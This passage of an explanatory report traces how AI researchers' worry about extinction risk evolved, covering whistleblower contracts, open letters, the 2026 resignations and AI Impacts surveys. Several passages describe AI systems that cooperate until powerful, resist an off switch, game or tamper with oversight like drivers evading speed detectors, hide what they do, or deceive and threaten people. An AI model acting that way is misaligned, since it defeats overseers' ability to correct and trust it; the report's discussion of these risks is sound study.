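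Gates also asked some of them whether they would consider working on alignment. Those who declined mostly said they had other priorities, had the wrong skills, or would need to see the problem in existing systems. Fear of what colleagues would think was not among the main reasons. About half a year later, 51% of those who replied to a follow-up said the interview had a lasting effect on their beliefs, and 15% said it had led them to do something new at work.

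These figures are rough. Gates did not ask everyone every question, and one person labeled most of the answers without a systematic second check. Some people may also have called the argument valid to be polite to an interviewer who had just explained it. And not everyone will admit to a stranger, even when promised anonymity, that they are embarrassed about what their colleagues might think.

### Contracts and whistleblowers

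Employees of AI companies faced a penalty that academics did not. In May 2024 the journalist Kelsey Piper reported in *Vox* that OpenAI asked departing employees to sign an agreement that forbade them ever to criticise the company or to mention that the agreement existed. Anyone who refused risked losing their vested equity, the stake in the company they had already earned, which could be worth far more than their salary.

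Daniel Kokotajlo, who had worked on AI governance at OpenAI, left that spring because he no longer trusted the company to behave responsibly as it approached AGI. He refused to sign, and said the equity he stood to lose was about 85% of his family's net worth. After the report appeared, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the company had never taken back anyone's vested equity, that he was embarrassed by the provision and that he had not known about it. *Vox* then published company documents containing the provision, some of them signed by Altman. OpenAI said it would not cancel vested equity, and it released former employees from the promise unless the promise bound both sides.

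Of the four costs, this one has the best evidence, because the threat was in writing and the company acknowledged it. OpenAI apparently never carried out the threat, but the threat alone was enough to keep people quiet. The agreement barred any mention of itself and covered every kind of criticism, so nobody can tell how many warnings about extinction it prevented.

In June 2024 thirteen current and former employees of AI companies published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Eleven were from OpenAI and two from Google DeepMind, and Bengio, Hinton and Russell endorsed the letter. The signatories asked companies not to enforce agreements that forbid criticism about risks, to create an anonymous channel to the board, regulators and independent experts, to support a culture of open criticism, and not to retaliate against people who go public after other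 channels have failed. They argued that ordinary whistleblower laws protect people who report illegal acts, but much of what worried them was legal. All four signatories who still worked at OpenAI withheld their names.

A California law signed in September 2025 has since addressed part of that problem. It forbids frontier AI developers to punish certain employees for reporting a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk, even if no other law has been broken. It also requires large developers to set up an anonymous internal reporting channel. But the law covers only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of serious safety incidents, so an engineer on another team who notices something alarming may not qualify.

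The European Union's AI Act extends existing whistleblower protections only to people who report breaches of the Act. The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in the US Senate in May 2025, is broader. As introduced, it would protect employees and contractors who report a failure to respond to a substantial danger from AI, and no employment contract could waive that protection.

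By September 2026 some employees were speaking under their own names. After Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic with a warning about extinction, Common Dreams reported that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research there, had put the chance of AI killing everyone within the next decade above 10%. Jason Wolfe of OpenAI called the current pace "frankly terrifying". This suggests that speaking had become safer since the anonymous signatures of 2024, though perhaps only for some. Hubinger's job is to study the danger, so saying that it exists hardly puts him at odds with his employer.

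Coxon also claimed that many colleagues privately shared his fear, and Alex Turner, who had left Google DeepMind that June, made a similar claim. If they are right, the companies may now be a better example of pluralistic ignorance than academia was. But both men had already decided to speak out, and neither said how many colleagues shared his view.

### Who else paid

Some of the harshest penalties went to researchers worried about harms other than extinction. Timnit Gebru, who co-led Google's team on the ethics of AI, lost her job in December 2020 after a dispute over *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, a paper about the present harms of large language models, such as bias and energy use. She said Google had fired her, while Google said it had accepted her resignation. Two months later Google dismissed the team's other leader, Margaret Mitchell, who had also worked on the paper, and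 accused her of moving confidential files out of the company.

Neither Krueger nor Russell describes anything as severe. Gebru's case suggests that companies punish criticism of their products and conduct, whether the critic is worried about bias now or extinction in twenty years. OpenAI's agreement is consistent with this, since it did not distinguish between these concerns.

By 2023 some sceptics felt that the pressure was now on them. Kyunghyun Cho, a computer scientist at New York University, complained to VentureBeat that June that talk of extinction was "sucking the air out of the room". He was objecting to a loss of attention, which matters to researchers but is not comparable to losing a job. Field observes that the online debate had turned tribal by 2025, with people calling each other "doomer" or "accelerationist", so at least some of the ridicule went both ways.

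Field's survey also suggests that concern had become an ordinary opinion. Of the 111 AI experts who answered, 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and only 17% agreed that safety work often slows progress and wastes time. Yet 43% thought that such risks were generally overstated. The response rate was 10%, and Field had recruited some participants through an AI safety fellowship, which probably raised the share who were concerned. Even so, the subject hardly seems to have been taboo among those who answered.

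### The missing witnesses

Nearly everyone who has described the stigma spoke up despite it. Krueger, Russell and Bengio all kept their careers and became well known. A student who took a supervisor's advice to choose a safer topic in 2014 would have left no rejected paper, resignation letter or interview. The lack of ruined careers in the record is therefore weak evidence that there were none. The surviving accounts also cannot show how many careers were ruined, and people who believe events have proved them right may remember more hostility than they faced.

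There is strong evidence that public ridicule occurred and that OpenAI threatened departing employees with a financial loss. There is moderately good evidence that worried academics felt out of place in the 2010s, since Krueger's testimony fits leading researchers' public dismissals of the risk at the time. The evidence is weak on whether academics lost jobs or grants for voicing concern. The only survey that could have revealed a hidden majority of worried researchers in 2022 found a minority, and the field had estimated its size correctly. Someone could still survey researchers directly about whether they have ever kept quiet about the risk and what they thought would happen if they spoke.

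## Which researchers changed their minds, and what reasons did they give?

Stuart Russell, Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio had each spent decades on AI before they warned the public that it might end humanity. Russell came to that view while AI systems were still weak, because of an argument about how engineers give machines their goals. Hinton and Bengio changed their minds in 2023, after language models had become far more capable than either had expected. Many of the researchers who made headlines in September 2026 had been worried for years, but had come to think that the danger was close.

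### 2014 to 2017: a call for research

One early convert was Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had no university post and popularised the worry online. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?*, he at first believed that AI would be friendly and later concluded that it could lead to human extinction.

Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) brought the argument to a much larger audience. He argued that a machine with any level of intelligence could have almost any goal, so a highly intelligent one would not necessarily be wise or kind. He also thought good behaviour in a weak machine proves little, because it might cooperate only until it was powerful enough to stop cooperating. He wanted gifted people to work out how to control superintelligent machines before anyone could build one, but he did not ask anybody to stop building AI.

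In May 2014 Russell wrote an article for *The Independent* with the physicists Stephen Hawking, Max Tegmark and Frank Wilczek. The film *Transcendence*, in which a dying scientist's mind lives on in a computer, had just opened, and they warned readers against dismissing highly intelligent machines as science fiction. They wrote that creating AI would be the biggest event in human history and might also be the last. They complained that hardly anyone outside a few small non-profit institutes was doing serious research on the problem.

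The first edition of Russell's textbook with Peter Norvig, from 1995, already discusses what would happen if the field succeeded, which may be why people date his warnings so differently. The reason he later gave for them was that AI researchers were building the wrong kind of machine. In the usual design, people specify an objective and the machine pursues it. People nearly always leave something out of the objective, and the more capable the machine, the more damage the omission does. In one of his examples, a machine told to cure cancer as fast as possible gives people tumours so that it can run more trials.

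His remedy is a machine that is uncertain about what people want. If such a machine estimates that a plan has a 60% chance of benefiting its owner by 10 units and a 40% chance of costing the owner 10, the expected benefit of going ahead is 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2. If it lets the owner look at the plan first and switch it off when the plan is bad, the expected benefit is 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6. By its own estimate, then, the machine does better if it leaves the off switch alone. A machine that is certain of its objective has no such reason to leave it alone. The calculation assumes that the owner can tell a good plan from a bad one, which gets harder as the machine's plans become too difficult for people to understand.

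Russell's reasoning does not depend on a forecast or an experiment. He could therefore hold his view when few AI systems could do anything alarming, and colleagues who wanted to see a dangerous system first could reasonably remain unconvinced.

In January 2015 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that Tegmark had co-founded, brought AI researchers together in Puerto Rico and published an open letter recommending more research on making AI systems "robust and beneficial". Thousands of people signed it, including Russell, Hinton, Bengio and Demis Hassabis of DeepMind. Yann LeCun and Oren Etzioni, two of the best-known sceptics, also signed. This was consistent with their scepticism, because the letter did not mention extinction and people who doubt that AI could cause it still want AI systems to work properly.

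Two years later the institute held a meeting at Asilomar, where AAAI's sceptical panel had met in 2009. Participants drafted principles, and the organisers kept the 23 that at least 90% of participants supported. One principle calls for planning and precautions against catastrophic or existential risks in proportion to their expected impact, and another calls for strict control of systems that can improve themselves. Hawking, Musk and Hassabis were among those who signed. The profession's vocabulary had clearly changed since 2009, but researchers who thought the expected impact was close to zero could still sign without committing to precautions against these risks.

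### 2023: Hinton and Bengio

In March 2023, about a week after OpenAI released its language model GPT-4, the Future of Life Institute published a much more demanding letter. The signatories called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and on governments to step in if the laboratories refused. More than 30,000 people eventually signed, including Bengio, Russell and Musk. No leading company paused, and Musk announced a new AI company, xAI, less than four months after the letter.

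Hinton did not sign, and was then still at Google. When he left that spring to speak freely, he explained his change of mind by comparing how people and neural networks share knowledge. A person's knowledge sits in the connections of one brain, and because no two brains have the same wiring, nobody can copy it directly into another. A teacher has to put it into sentences, each of which carries little information, and the pupil has to rebuild it from them. A neural network's knowledge is a list of numbers called weights. Engineers can load the same weights into thousands of computers, let each copy learn from different material, and then average the changes so that every copy benefits from what the others learned. Hinton told the BBC that it was as if 10,000 people all knew something as soon as one of them had learned it.

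Hinton also compared the size of the brain with that of language models. A human brain has roughly 100 trillion connections, while the language models of 2023 had perhaps a hundredth as many and still stored far more facts than any one person knows. He inferred that their method of learning might be better than the brain's. For most of his career he had assumed that the brain's method was better and that neural networks would improve as they became more like brains.

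Engineers had been copying weights to train networks on many machines at once for years before 2023, as Hinton knew. He changed his estimate of how much this ability mattered once he saw how well the resulting systems could reason. His argument supports only the first step in the case for existential risk, that machines could become more capable than people. For the later steps he relied on a version of instrumental convergence. The sharing is also more limited than Hinton's image of 10,000 people suggests. Companies usually fix a model's weights before release, so the copies that answer users' questions do not automatically pool what they encounter.

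Bengio based his case on two assumptions in a May 2023 essay on how "rogue" AIs might arise. The first is that brains are biological machines, so nothing in principle prevents an artificial machine from matching them. The second is that a computer with a human's ability to learn would surpass humans, because it would also have more memory and faster communication. If both are true, somebody could build a superintelligent system that pursues goals independently. That system could cause a catastrophe because a malicious person gave it a destructive goal, or because well-meaning developers failed to give it the goal they intended. Bengio therefore never separated misuse from loss of control as sharply as the British government did.

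Bengio still gives both reasons. In *"We're racing towards huge dangers," AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio says*, a CBS News interview from late 2026, he says that intelligence can serve very bad goals, whether people's or the AI's own. He compares today's training to rewarding drivers for arriving early while placing speed detectors along the road. The drivers learn where the detectors are and slow down only there, and very clever ones might tamper with them. As scientific director of the non-profit LawZero, he is looking for a way to train systems that would behave well even where nobody could catch them.

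Hinton and Bengio changed their minds because new evidence led them to think AI might match or surpass human intelligence sooner than they had expected. Hinton said in May 2023 that he had once thought machines smarter than people were 30 to 50 years away or more, but now expected them in 5 to 20 years, without much confidence. Bengio told a US Senate hearing that July that many researchers had once expected human-level AI to take decades or even centuries and now thought it might take a few years. He had also written that he would probably not have signed the pause letter a year earlier, and that he had changed his opinion because of the unexpected acceleration in AI.

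In both cases the new evidence was mainly about capability. ChatGPT and GPT-4 could write, reason and hold a conversation, but they had not tried to escape anyone's control. Hinton and Bengio had learned how fast the technology was moving, but little about whether it would act against people. The speed still gave them a reason to change their minds, because both already had access to an argument for the danger. Bengio had read Russell's argument in 2019 without letting it affect him. Such arguments were much harder to set aside once superintelligence seemed close.

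On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published its one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, along with dangers such as pandemics and nuclear war. The Center's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) lists Hinton, Bengio, Russell and Norvig among the signatories, as well as Andrew Barto, who co-wrote the standard textbook on reinforcement learning. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Hassabis and Dario Amodei of Anthropic also signed, although none of them had signed the pause letter.

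The Center for AI Safety deliberately kept the statement to one sentence. It explained in a preamble that people could find it hard to voice concern about the most severe risks, and that it hoped a succinct statement would overcome this. Being so short, the statement gives no probability, date, cause or remedy, so a signatory worried about engineered plagues and another worried about a machine that resists shutdown could both agree with it.

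### 2025 and 2026: a closer danger

The next large statement was far more specific about the remedy. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was broad scientific consensus that it could be done safely and strong public support. Hinton, Bengio and Russell signed, and the Center for AI Safety counted more than 50,000 signatories. By March 2026 the campaign had spread well beyond computer science. That month the actors' union SAG-AFTRA, the American Federation of Teachers and the Congress of Christian Leaders, among others, endorsed *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), a statement about keeping humans in charge of AI.

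Employees of AI companies published "Pacing the Frontier" on 28 July 2026. They wrote that leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research, and that society may need "the option to buy time" (quoted in Reece, 2026). According to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*, they asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". The Los Angeles Times later reported that the signatories had urged the government to coordinate a global slowdown, but they had asked only for the means to slow development if that became necessary.

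In *Pacing the Frontier*, akrolsmir (2026) posted a copy of the first day's list on a site for programmers. It has 1,134 entries, including 533 from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI, 191 from Google and 62 from Meta. Amodei signed, as did Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Joseph Carlsmith, who now works at Anthropic and had earlier divided the case for existential risk into six premises. Willison reports that the total had reached 1,324 by early August. More than three-quarters of the first day's signatories gave their names. In 2024, by contrast, every current OpenAI employee who signed the letter on the right to warn stayed anonymous. But the employers' attitude had changed too. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, thezvi reports that both OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the new letter within a day of publication. Signing it therefore carried little risk of angering an employer.

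#### September 2026

Jacob Coxon, who was on that list, resigned from Anthropic on 8 September and accused Anthropic and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives". The 27-year-old had spent three years training language models at the two companies. In *AI researchers say industry is 'gambling with our lives'*, Chivers (2026) summarises his charge that Anthropic believed itself to be the only responsible laboratory and was therefore racing to reach superintelligence first. Coxon told the *Wall Street Journal* that in the most extreme scenarios the process could slip out of control by the end of 2027, according to Infostart's Hungarian news report *Az emberiség jövőjét teszik kockára az AI vezető fejlesztői* (2026). He said he was frightened by the use of AI to make itself more intelligent, rather than by anything the models could already do.

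His signature in July shows that he already knew about the subject before September, though he had since changed his mind about whether to stay. Many of the colleagues who supported him may not have been new to it either. Evan Hubinger had been working on the danger at Anthropic long before he posted his estimate of more than 10%. Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) reproduces his post, in which he adds that Anthropic is trying its best but has no plan yet for aligning a superintelligence and is not clearly on track to get one. Anna Wang, also of Anthropic, wrote that there was no viable scientific plan for the risks of AI that improves itself. Jason Wolfe of OpenAI agreed that things could go badly in several ways but said he did not know his probability of literal extinction.

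Paul Christiano had been worried for longer than most of them. Chivers notes that he wrote an influential paper on AI safety with Amodei in 2016, and he led alignment research at OpenAI until 2021. The day after Coxon resigned, OpenAI announced that Christiano was joining the board of its non-profit foundation. Raj's *OpenAI board member says firm not doing enough, warns of catastrophic risks* quotes a statement in which Christiano wrote that he now saw a meaningful risk of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term". He did not think the industry, including OpenAI, was on track to reduce that risk to an acceptable level.

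Christiano gave three reasons. First, AI systems might soon take over AI research entirely, and could then make more progress in algorithms in six months than people have made since 2017, when researchers invented the design behind today's language models. Second, training by reward could give systems a motive to seize resources and hide what they were doing. Third, he argued that recent incidents had shown that such behaviour was no longer theoretical. Mint's *After Anthropic's Jacob Coxon, OpenAI's new safety hire Paul Christiano warns* gives his forecast of when AI could fully automate research as anywhere from several months to several years.

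By November he was giving probabilities for the near future. In *Paul Christiano*, a podcast interview, Patel (2026) asked him how likely AI was to take over or disempower humanity within the next 6 to 12 months. Christiano answered that over the next year it was "more like a 10% risk than a 1% risk". He also gave roughly a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year if development did not slow down. He described a shift from a hypothetical risk at some unknown date to a severe one within months.

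Christiano's 10% is for the loss of human control within one year, while Hubinger's is for the death of everyone within ten, so one should not be read as confirming the other. Hinton was answering a different question again when he told the BBC in September that a 10% chance of extinction was a reasonable estimate. At a conference in October, Alex Turner, formerly of Google DeepMind, gave a one-in-three chance that AI would kill humanity within ten years, according to *Ex-Google Researcher Claims AI Could 'Kill Mankind' in the Next Decade* (2026), a report in the tabloid RadarOnline. None of the four derived his figure from a calculation that others could check.

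#### The argument about automated research

The fullest statement of the new reasoning appeared the same September in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026), a paper by 22 researchers on the intelligence explosion that I. J. Good had described in 1966. The 22 researchers include Hinton, Bengio, Pachocki and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic. They also include Eric Horvitz of Microsoft, who had co-chaired the AAAI panel that doubted such an explosion would happen. The panel's report gave the members' general view and not his own, so it does not prove that he changed his mind, but he has now put his name to a very different view.

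Chan and colleagues start from what companies report about themselves. Anthropic reports that AI systems wrote a low single-digit percentage of its approved code in January 2025 and over 80% in May 2026. If AI systems go on to do most of the research, each improvement enlarges and speeds up the workforce that makes the next one. But new ideas also get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones. The returns to research effort, *r*, measure the balance between these two effects. Progress fades when *r* is below 1, continues at a constant pace when it is exactly 1, and accelerates when it is above 1.

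The best estimates that Chan and colleagues cite put *r* between 1.2 and 1.9 in three areas of AI research. If *r* stayed in that range after full automation and nothing else slowed research, the pace of progress would increase tenfold within about a year and a half. But progress could be slower because experiments need computing power, training runs can last three months or more, and some tasks may be hard to automate. Chan and colleagues say that the evidence on computing power is mixed and that they have no direct evidence of how much slow processes would limit progress. They also say that automation has not yet increased productivity enough to set off an explosion. They conclude only that one is possible and that governments should prepare for it.

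In 2023, Hinton and Bengio said they had been struck by what a finished model could do, while the paper is about how quickly models might produce their own successors. Its prediction is also easier to test. Outsiders could check it if they knew how much research AI systems do and how much that speeds up the work, which is one reason Chan and colleagues want companies to report such figures.

Pachocki had made a related point in an essay earlier that month. As Infostart summarises it, he urged "extreme caution" because developers grow modern AI systems more than they design them, and the results sometimes surprise even the people who trained them. But he saw an argument for continuing to develop AI quickly, since society may need advanced AI to defend itself against other AI systems.

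#### Amodei's call to slow down

On 12 September Amodei published "We Must Pace the Frontier", calling on the industry to slow down until safety research could catch up. According to Holland & Knight's legal analysis, *AI Pacing Agreements*, he wanted to act now mainly because the use of AI to build better AI was shortening the time between generations of models, and because the Hugging Face incident had shown that existing safeguards were not good enough. His plan would first give independent evaluators continuing access inside each company, much like that of employees. Companies would then coordinate with each other, and countries would do so after them. Altman and Musk supported the call the same day.

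Amodei too was already on record as taking extinction seriously, because he had signed the 2023 statement. He has now endorsed slowing down, though he stopped well short of endorsing a halt. But the law firm Holland & Knight warns that US antitrust law could treat even a pact among rival companies to develop products more slowly as an illegal agreement to restrict output.

At the end of November Amodei added that Anthropic would start training its next model in January instead of November, and would wait 14 days before using any new frontier model to help build a more capable one. He wanted Congress to make every company wait 60 to 90 days. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a blog post critical of the company, points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original schedule, and that the company had already told investors in October about a delay of more than a month. The objection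 has some merit, because a commitment that only the company can check is hard to distinguish from a plan it would have followed anyway. Christiano had himself asked the world to judge AI developers by behaviour that outsiders can verify.

#### The same belief, different conclusions

Coxon left a company because he thought the danger was grave, and Christiano joined a company's board a day later for the same reason. Other researchers disagreed in the same way in interviews that the non-profit Palisade Research published in the autumn. Palisade interviewed 22 people and had released 12 of the interviews, all with current or former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Anthropic, when the Czech technology site SMARTmania described the series. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind put the chance of extinction at 10% or more, which he called absurdly high, and said he would leave if he did not believe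 his work reduced the risk. Jeffrey Ladish left Anthropic because he thought AI needed real government oversight. Geoffrey Irving, who put the risk at about 50%, told Reuters that companies exaggerate how far they depend on one another and could simply stop on their own.

Bengio now sides with those who would stop. In his CBS interview, he says that even safety researchers inside the companies contribute to the race in some ways, and that people there who care about humanity should reconsider what they are doing. He had moved up his estimate of when things could go wrong after Anthropic's Mythos model showed its hacking abilities, and he moved it up again after the Hugging Face incident. Unlike in 2023, some of the evidence that changed his mind was of AI systems doing things nobody had asked them to do.

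Others criticised Anthropic itself. In November, shortly before the company sold shares to the public, at least 80 people signed what they called the "misanthropic statement", including Tegmark and Judea Pearl, a winner of the Turing Award, computing's highest honour. The National's *Anthropic IPO not worth 'risking lives of loved ones', petitioners say* (2026) quotes their central complaint, that Anthropic warns of self-improving AI escaping human control and "yet races to build it first".

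### What the signatories committed themselves to

A signature on one of these texts can mean anything from a wish for more research to support for a legal ban.

| Text | What the signatories or authors asked for | What they had to do themselves |
|---|---|---|
| Puerto Rico open letter, January 2015 | More research on making AI robust and beneficial | Nothing |
| Asilomar principles, January 2017 | Precautions in proportion to the expected harm | Follow the principles, which nobody enforces |
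| Pause letter, March 2023 | A halt of at least six months to training systems more powerful than GPT-4 | Stop, if they were training one |
| Statement on extinction risk, May 2023 | Treatment of the risk as a global priority | Nothing specific |
| Superintelligence statement, October 2025 | A ban until scientists agree it is safe and the public supports it | Nothing until a law exists |
| Pacing the Frontier, July 2026 | US support for tools that could slow AI development | Nothing |
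| "We Must Pace the Frontier", September 2026 | A coordinated slowdown | Let outside evaluators into Anthropic |
| Intelligence explosion paper, September 2026 | Company reporting, ways to constrain an explosion, emergency plans | Nothing |

The requests sometimes became weaker over time. The pause letter demanded far more than the statement that followed two months later, and the October 2025 campaign for a ban demanded more than the employees' letter of July 2026. Company leaders signed the milder texts but not most of the stronger ones, partly because organisers who want both Altman and Bengio to sign have to find wording that both can accept.

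Between 2023 and 2026, company leaders went from calling the prevention of extinction a priority to saying that the industry should slow down. But a chief executive who wants everyone to slow down together gives up little until the others agree. Anthropic's evaluators and its 14-day wait are among the few measures in this history that bind a company whether or not its rivals act, and they are small compared with the danger Amodei describes.

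### Who did not move

LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, saw the same chatbots in 2023 but did not change his mind. The three had the same expertise and much the same evidence, so the evidence alone cannot explain why only two of them changed their minds. Much depended on what each already believed about how close language models were to real intelligence and whether engineers would build in adequate safeguards.

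Other optimists make two more general arguments, according to the Los Angeles Times: that people averted most feared catastrophes, from nuclear power to the Y2K computer bug, by noticing the problems and fixing them, and that an AI would need human help to build and control things in the physical world. The first argument depends on people getting a second chance after a failure, and those who fear a superintelligence deny that they would. The need for human help is a real obstacle for an AI on its own, but less of one if it can hire, deceive or threaten people.

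No leader at Meta, where LeCun was chief AI scientist, had signed the 2023 statement when it was released. By July 2026 Shengjia Zhao, the chief scientist of Meta AI, had signed Pacing the Frontier. That November Alexandr Wang, the company's chief AI officer, warned that people could lose control of AI that improves itself, according to Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow*. Wang had joined Meta only in 2025, so the company's position may have changed because its staff did, without any one person changing their mind.

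The same problem affects any attempt to infer a profession's opinion from a list of famous names. Signatories are people whom the organisers reached and who agreed with the text, and nobody records who read it and declined. The 191 Google employees on the July list work for a company with well over 100,000 staff, most of whom have nothing to do with frontier AI, so it isn't clear what total to compare them with. Palisade's interviewers acknowledge that they found people through their own contacts, that most of those who accepted had something they wanted to say, and that members of safety teams are over-represented.

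Adding up the names on these texts also makes the movement look broader than it is, because some people are counted several times. Dawn Song, a leading researcher on computer security, signed the 2023 statement and the July 2026 letter and co-wrote the September paper with 21 others. Hinton's and Bengio's names appear on most of the important texts since 2023.

Lists of signatories can even support opposing views. In July 2023 BCS, the British professional body for computing, published an open letter calling AI a force for good, not an existential threat to humanity. More than 1,300 people signed it, about as many as had signed Pacing the Frontier by early August 2026.

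## Have AI researchers as a body become more worried?

The researchers who sign open letters are a small share of their profession, so finding out whether the rest have become more worried requires asking a broad group the same questions repeatedly. AI Impacts runs the longest series of such surveys, in 2016, 2022, 2023 and December 2024. Over those eight years, researchers came to expect very capable machines much sooner, but the probability they gave to the worst outcomes rose only slightly.

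### Earlier polls

In 1972 the British AI pioneer Donald Michie polled 67 British and American computer scientists working in or near machine intelligence. Among other things, he asked about the risk that intelligent machines would eventually take over human affairs. According to Müller and Bostrom, about half of those who answered this question called the risk negligible, most of the rest called it substantial, and a few called it overwhelming. Michie reported little else about the poll, so it is a poor baseline, but worry was evidently not rare among these specialists at the time.

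The closest forerunner of the AI Impacts surveys is a poll Müller and Bostrom ran between November 2012 and May 2013. They wrote to 549 people and 170 replied. They defined HLMI as a machine that can carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human, an easier standard than AI Impacts later chose. Respondents assumed that such a machine would exist at some point and divided 100% probability among five possible long-run effects on humanity, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (existential catastrophe)". On average, they gave the worst outcome a probability of 18%.

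That average depends heavily on whom the pollsters asked. Of the 170 respondents, 115 had attended conferences that Müller and Bostrom had organised or hosted, on the philosophy of AI or on AGI. The philosophy group gave the worst outcome an 18% chance on average, and the AGI group gave it 24%. Members of the Greek association for AI gave it 6%, and the 29 who replied from a list of the 100 most cited AI authors gave it 8%. Anyone who compares the overall 18% with a later survey of ordinary AI researchers may therefore see a fall in concern that never happened. The 8% from the most cited authors is a fairer starting point, although it comes from only 29 people.

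### The four rounds

In 2016 and 2022 the invitations went to authors at NeurIPS and ICML, two major machine learning conferences. Since 2023 they have gone to authors at six venues, some of which cover a wider range of AI topics. Each round draws a new list of authors, so a change between rounds can mean that researchers changed their minds or that different researchers answered.

Two kinds of question cover the worst outcomes. Since 2016, respondents have divided 100% probability among five long-run effects of HLMI, as in the earlier poll, the worst being "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". Since 2022, they have also estimated the probability of extinction or severe disempowerment, in either the general wording or the one about losing control. AI Impacts' *FAQ* describes a third wording, added in 2023, that covers only the next 100 years. Nearly everyone who starts the survey answers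 both kinds of question.

| Survey | Invited | Answered | Response rate | Year by which HLMI has a 50% chance | "Extremely bad" effect of HLMI | Extinction or severe disempowerment, general wording |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Müller and Bostrom, 2012–13 | 549 | 170 | 31% | 2040 (easier definition) | Mean 18% | Not asked |
| AI Impacts, 2016 | 1,634 | 352 | 21% | 2061 | Median 5% | Not asked |
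| AI Impacts, June–August 2022 | 4,271 | 738 | 17% | 2059 | Median 5%, mean 14% | Median 5% |
| AI Impacts, October 2023 | About 20,000 | 2,778 | 15% | 2047 | Median 5%, mean 9% | Median 5%, mean 16.2% |
| AI Impacts, December 2024 | 19,874 | 2,052 | 10% | 2042 | – | Median 10%, mean 18.3% |

The figures for 2024 come from Portfolio, whose article covers the newer question but not the "extremely bad" one. The analysis includes only 1,580 of the 2,052 people who replied in that round, because AI Impacts had invited the others by mistake. The response rate for 2023 excludes bounced invitations. For the HLMI dates since 2016, AI Impacts averages everyone's probabilities for each year and reports the year in which that average reaches 50%, so the dates are not a typical researcher's answer.

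Comparing answers to the two kinds of question would create a false trend. In the same 2023 survey, the average answer was 9% for an "extremely bad" effect and 16.2% for extinction or severe disempowerment. If anything, the first figure should be higher, because it assumes that HLMI exists and covers any extremely bad outcome. The format probably explains much of the gap, since the first question made respondents divide 100% among five outcomes and leave room for the good ones, while the second asked about one disaster on its own. Setting the 9% from 2023 beside the 18.3% from 2024 would suggest that researchers' fear had doubled in 14 months, but most of that difference already existed between the two questions in 2023.

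### Before and after ChatGPT

AI Impacts finished its 2022 survey about three months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. By the next survey, in October 2023, GPT-4 was out and well-known researchers had signed both the pause letter and the statement on extinction risk. If those events had alarmed the field as a whole, respondents should have been more worried in 2023 than in 2022.

Researchers came to expect HLMI much sooner. Their forecast date moved only two years earlier between 2016 and 2022, but it moved 12 years earlier between 2022 and 2023, from 2059 to 2047. (Grace and colleagues put the change at 13 years.) By the end of 2024 the date was 2042. Researchers thought HLMI was 45 years away in 2016 and 18 years away in 2024. Eight years of that 27-year difference are due to the passage of time, and the other 19 to revised forecasts.

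The dates themselves are not very reliable. Machines at the level of HLMI could presumably do every job, yet when the survey asked in 2024 when machines would be able to take over every occupation, researchers gave an even chance of this by 2098, 56 years after their date for HLMI. According to Portfolio, AI Impacts does not know why the gap is so large, though differences in how the questions define and word the two milestones may contribute. AI Impacts' reanalysis of the data, *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, found that others report the HLMI date far more often than the one for full automation, so readers mostly see the more dramatic number. The shift towards earlier dates is more believable than any of the dates, because the date for full automation also moved earlier, from 2164 in the 2022 round to 2116 in 2023 and 2098 in 2024.

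Estimates of the chance of catastrophe did not rise. The median for an "extremely bad" effect was 5% in 2016, 2022 and 2023. The general extinction question had a median of 5% in both 2022 and 2023, and the version about losing control had a median of 10% both times. The mean for an "extremely bad" effect seems to have fallen from 14% to 9%, but this comparison comes from Rose-Hulman's *Thousand Authors*, course slides that leave unclear which question the figures refer to. AI Impacts had also expanded its survey from two venues to six in between, so the fall may reflect who answered rather than anything researchers had learned. The 9% mean was almost the same as the 8% that the most cited authors had given ten years earlier.

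Researchers moved their forecasts for HLMI more than a decade closer but did not rate it any more dangerous. Hinton and Bengio became alarmed in 2023 largely because they had come to think that superintelligence was near, and the survey's questions hardly measure that kind of alarm. Respondents to the older question are told to assume that HLMI will exist, so its date matters only to those who think an early arrival leaves too little time to prepare. The newer question is worded generally and has no deadline. A 40-year-old researcher who expected HLMI in 2060 might have put the chance of catastrophe at 5%. A year later she might expect HLMI in 2045 and still answer 5%, although the danger would now fall within her career instead of after it.

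Researchers may therefore have come to feel more urgency even though the medians did not change. But the unchanged medians are evidence that ChatGPT and the open letters of 2023 did not convince researchers in general that AI was more likely to end in disaster. Most researchers had already put that chance at a few per cent or more, and they still did afterwards.

### Did the estimated risk double in 2024?

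The median answer to the general extinction question doubled from 5% in 2023 to 10% in December 2024, but rounding exaggerates the change. People who estimate a small probability tend to choose a round number such as 1, 5 or 10% rather than 7%, so the median stays on one popular number for years and then jumps to the next.

Suppose that 51 of 100 researchers answer 5% or less, including at least two who answer exactly 5%, and the other 49 answer 10% or more. The median is 5%. If two researchers then raise their answers from 5% to 10% and nobody else changes theirs, the median doubles to 10%, while the mean rises by only a tenth of a percentage point.

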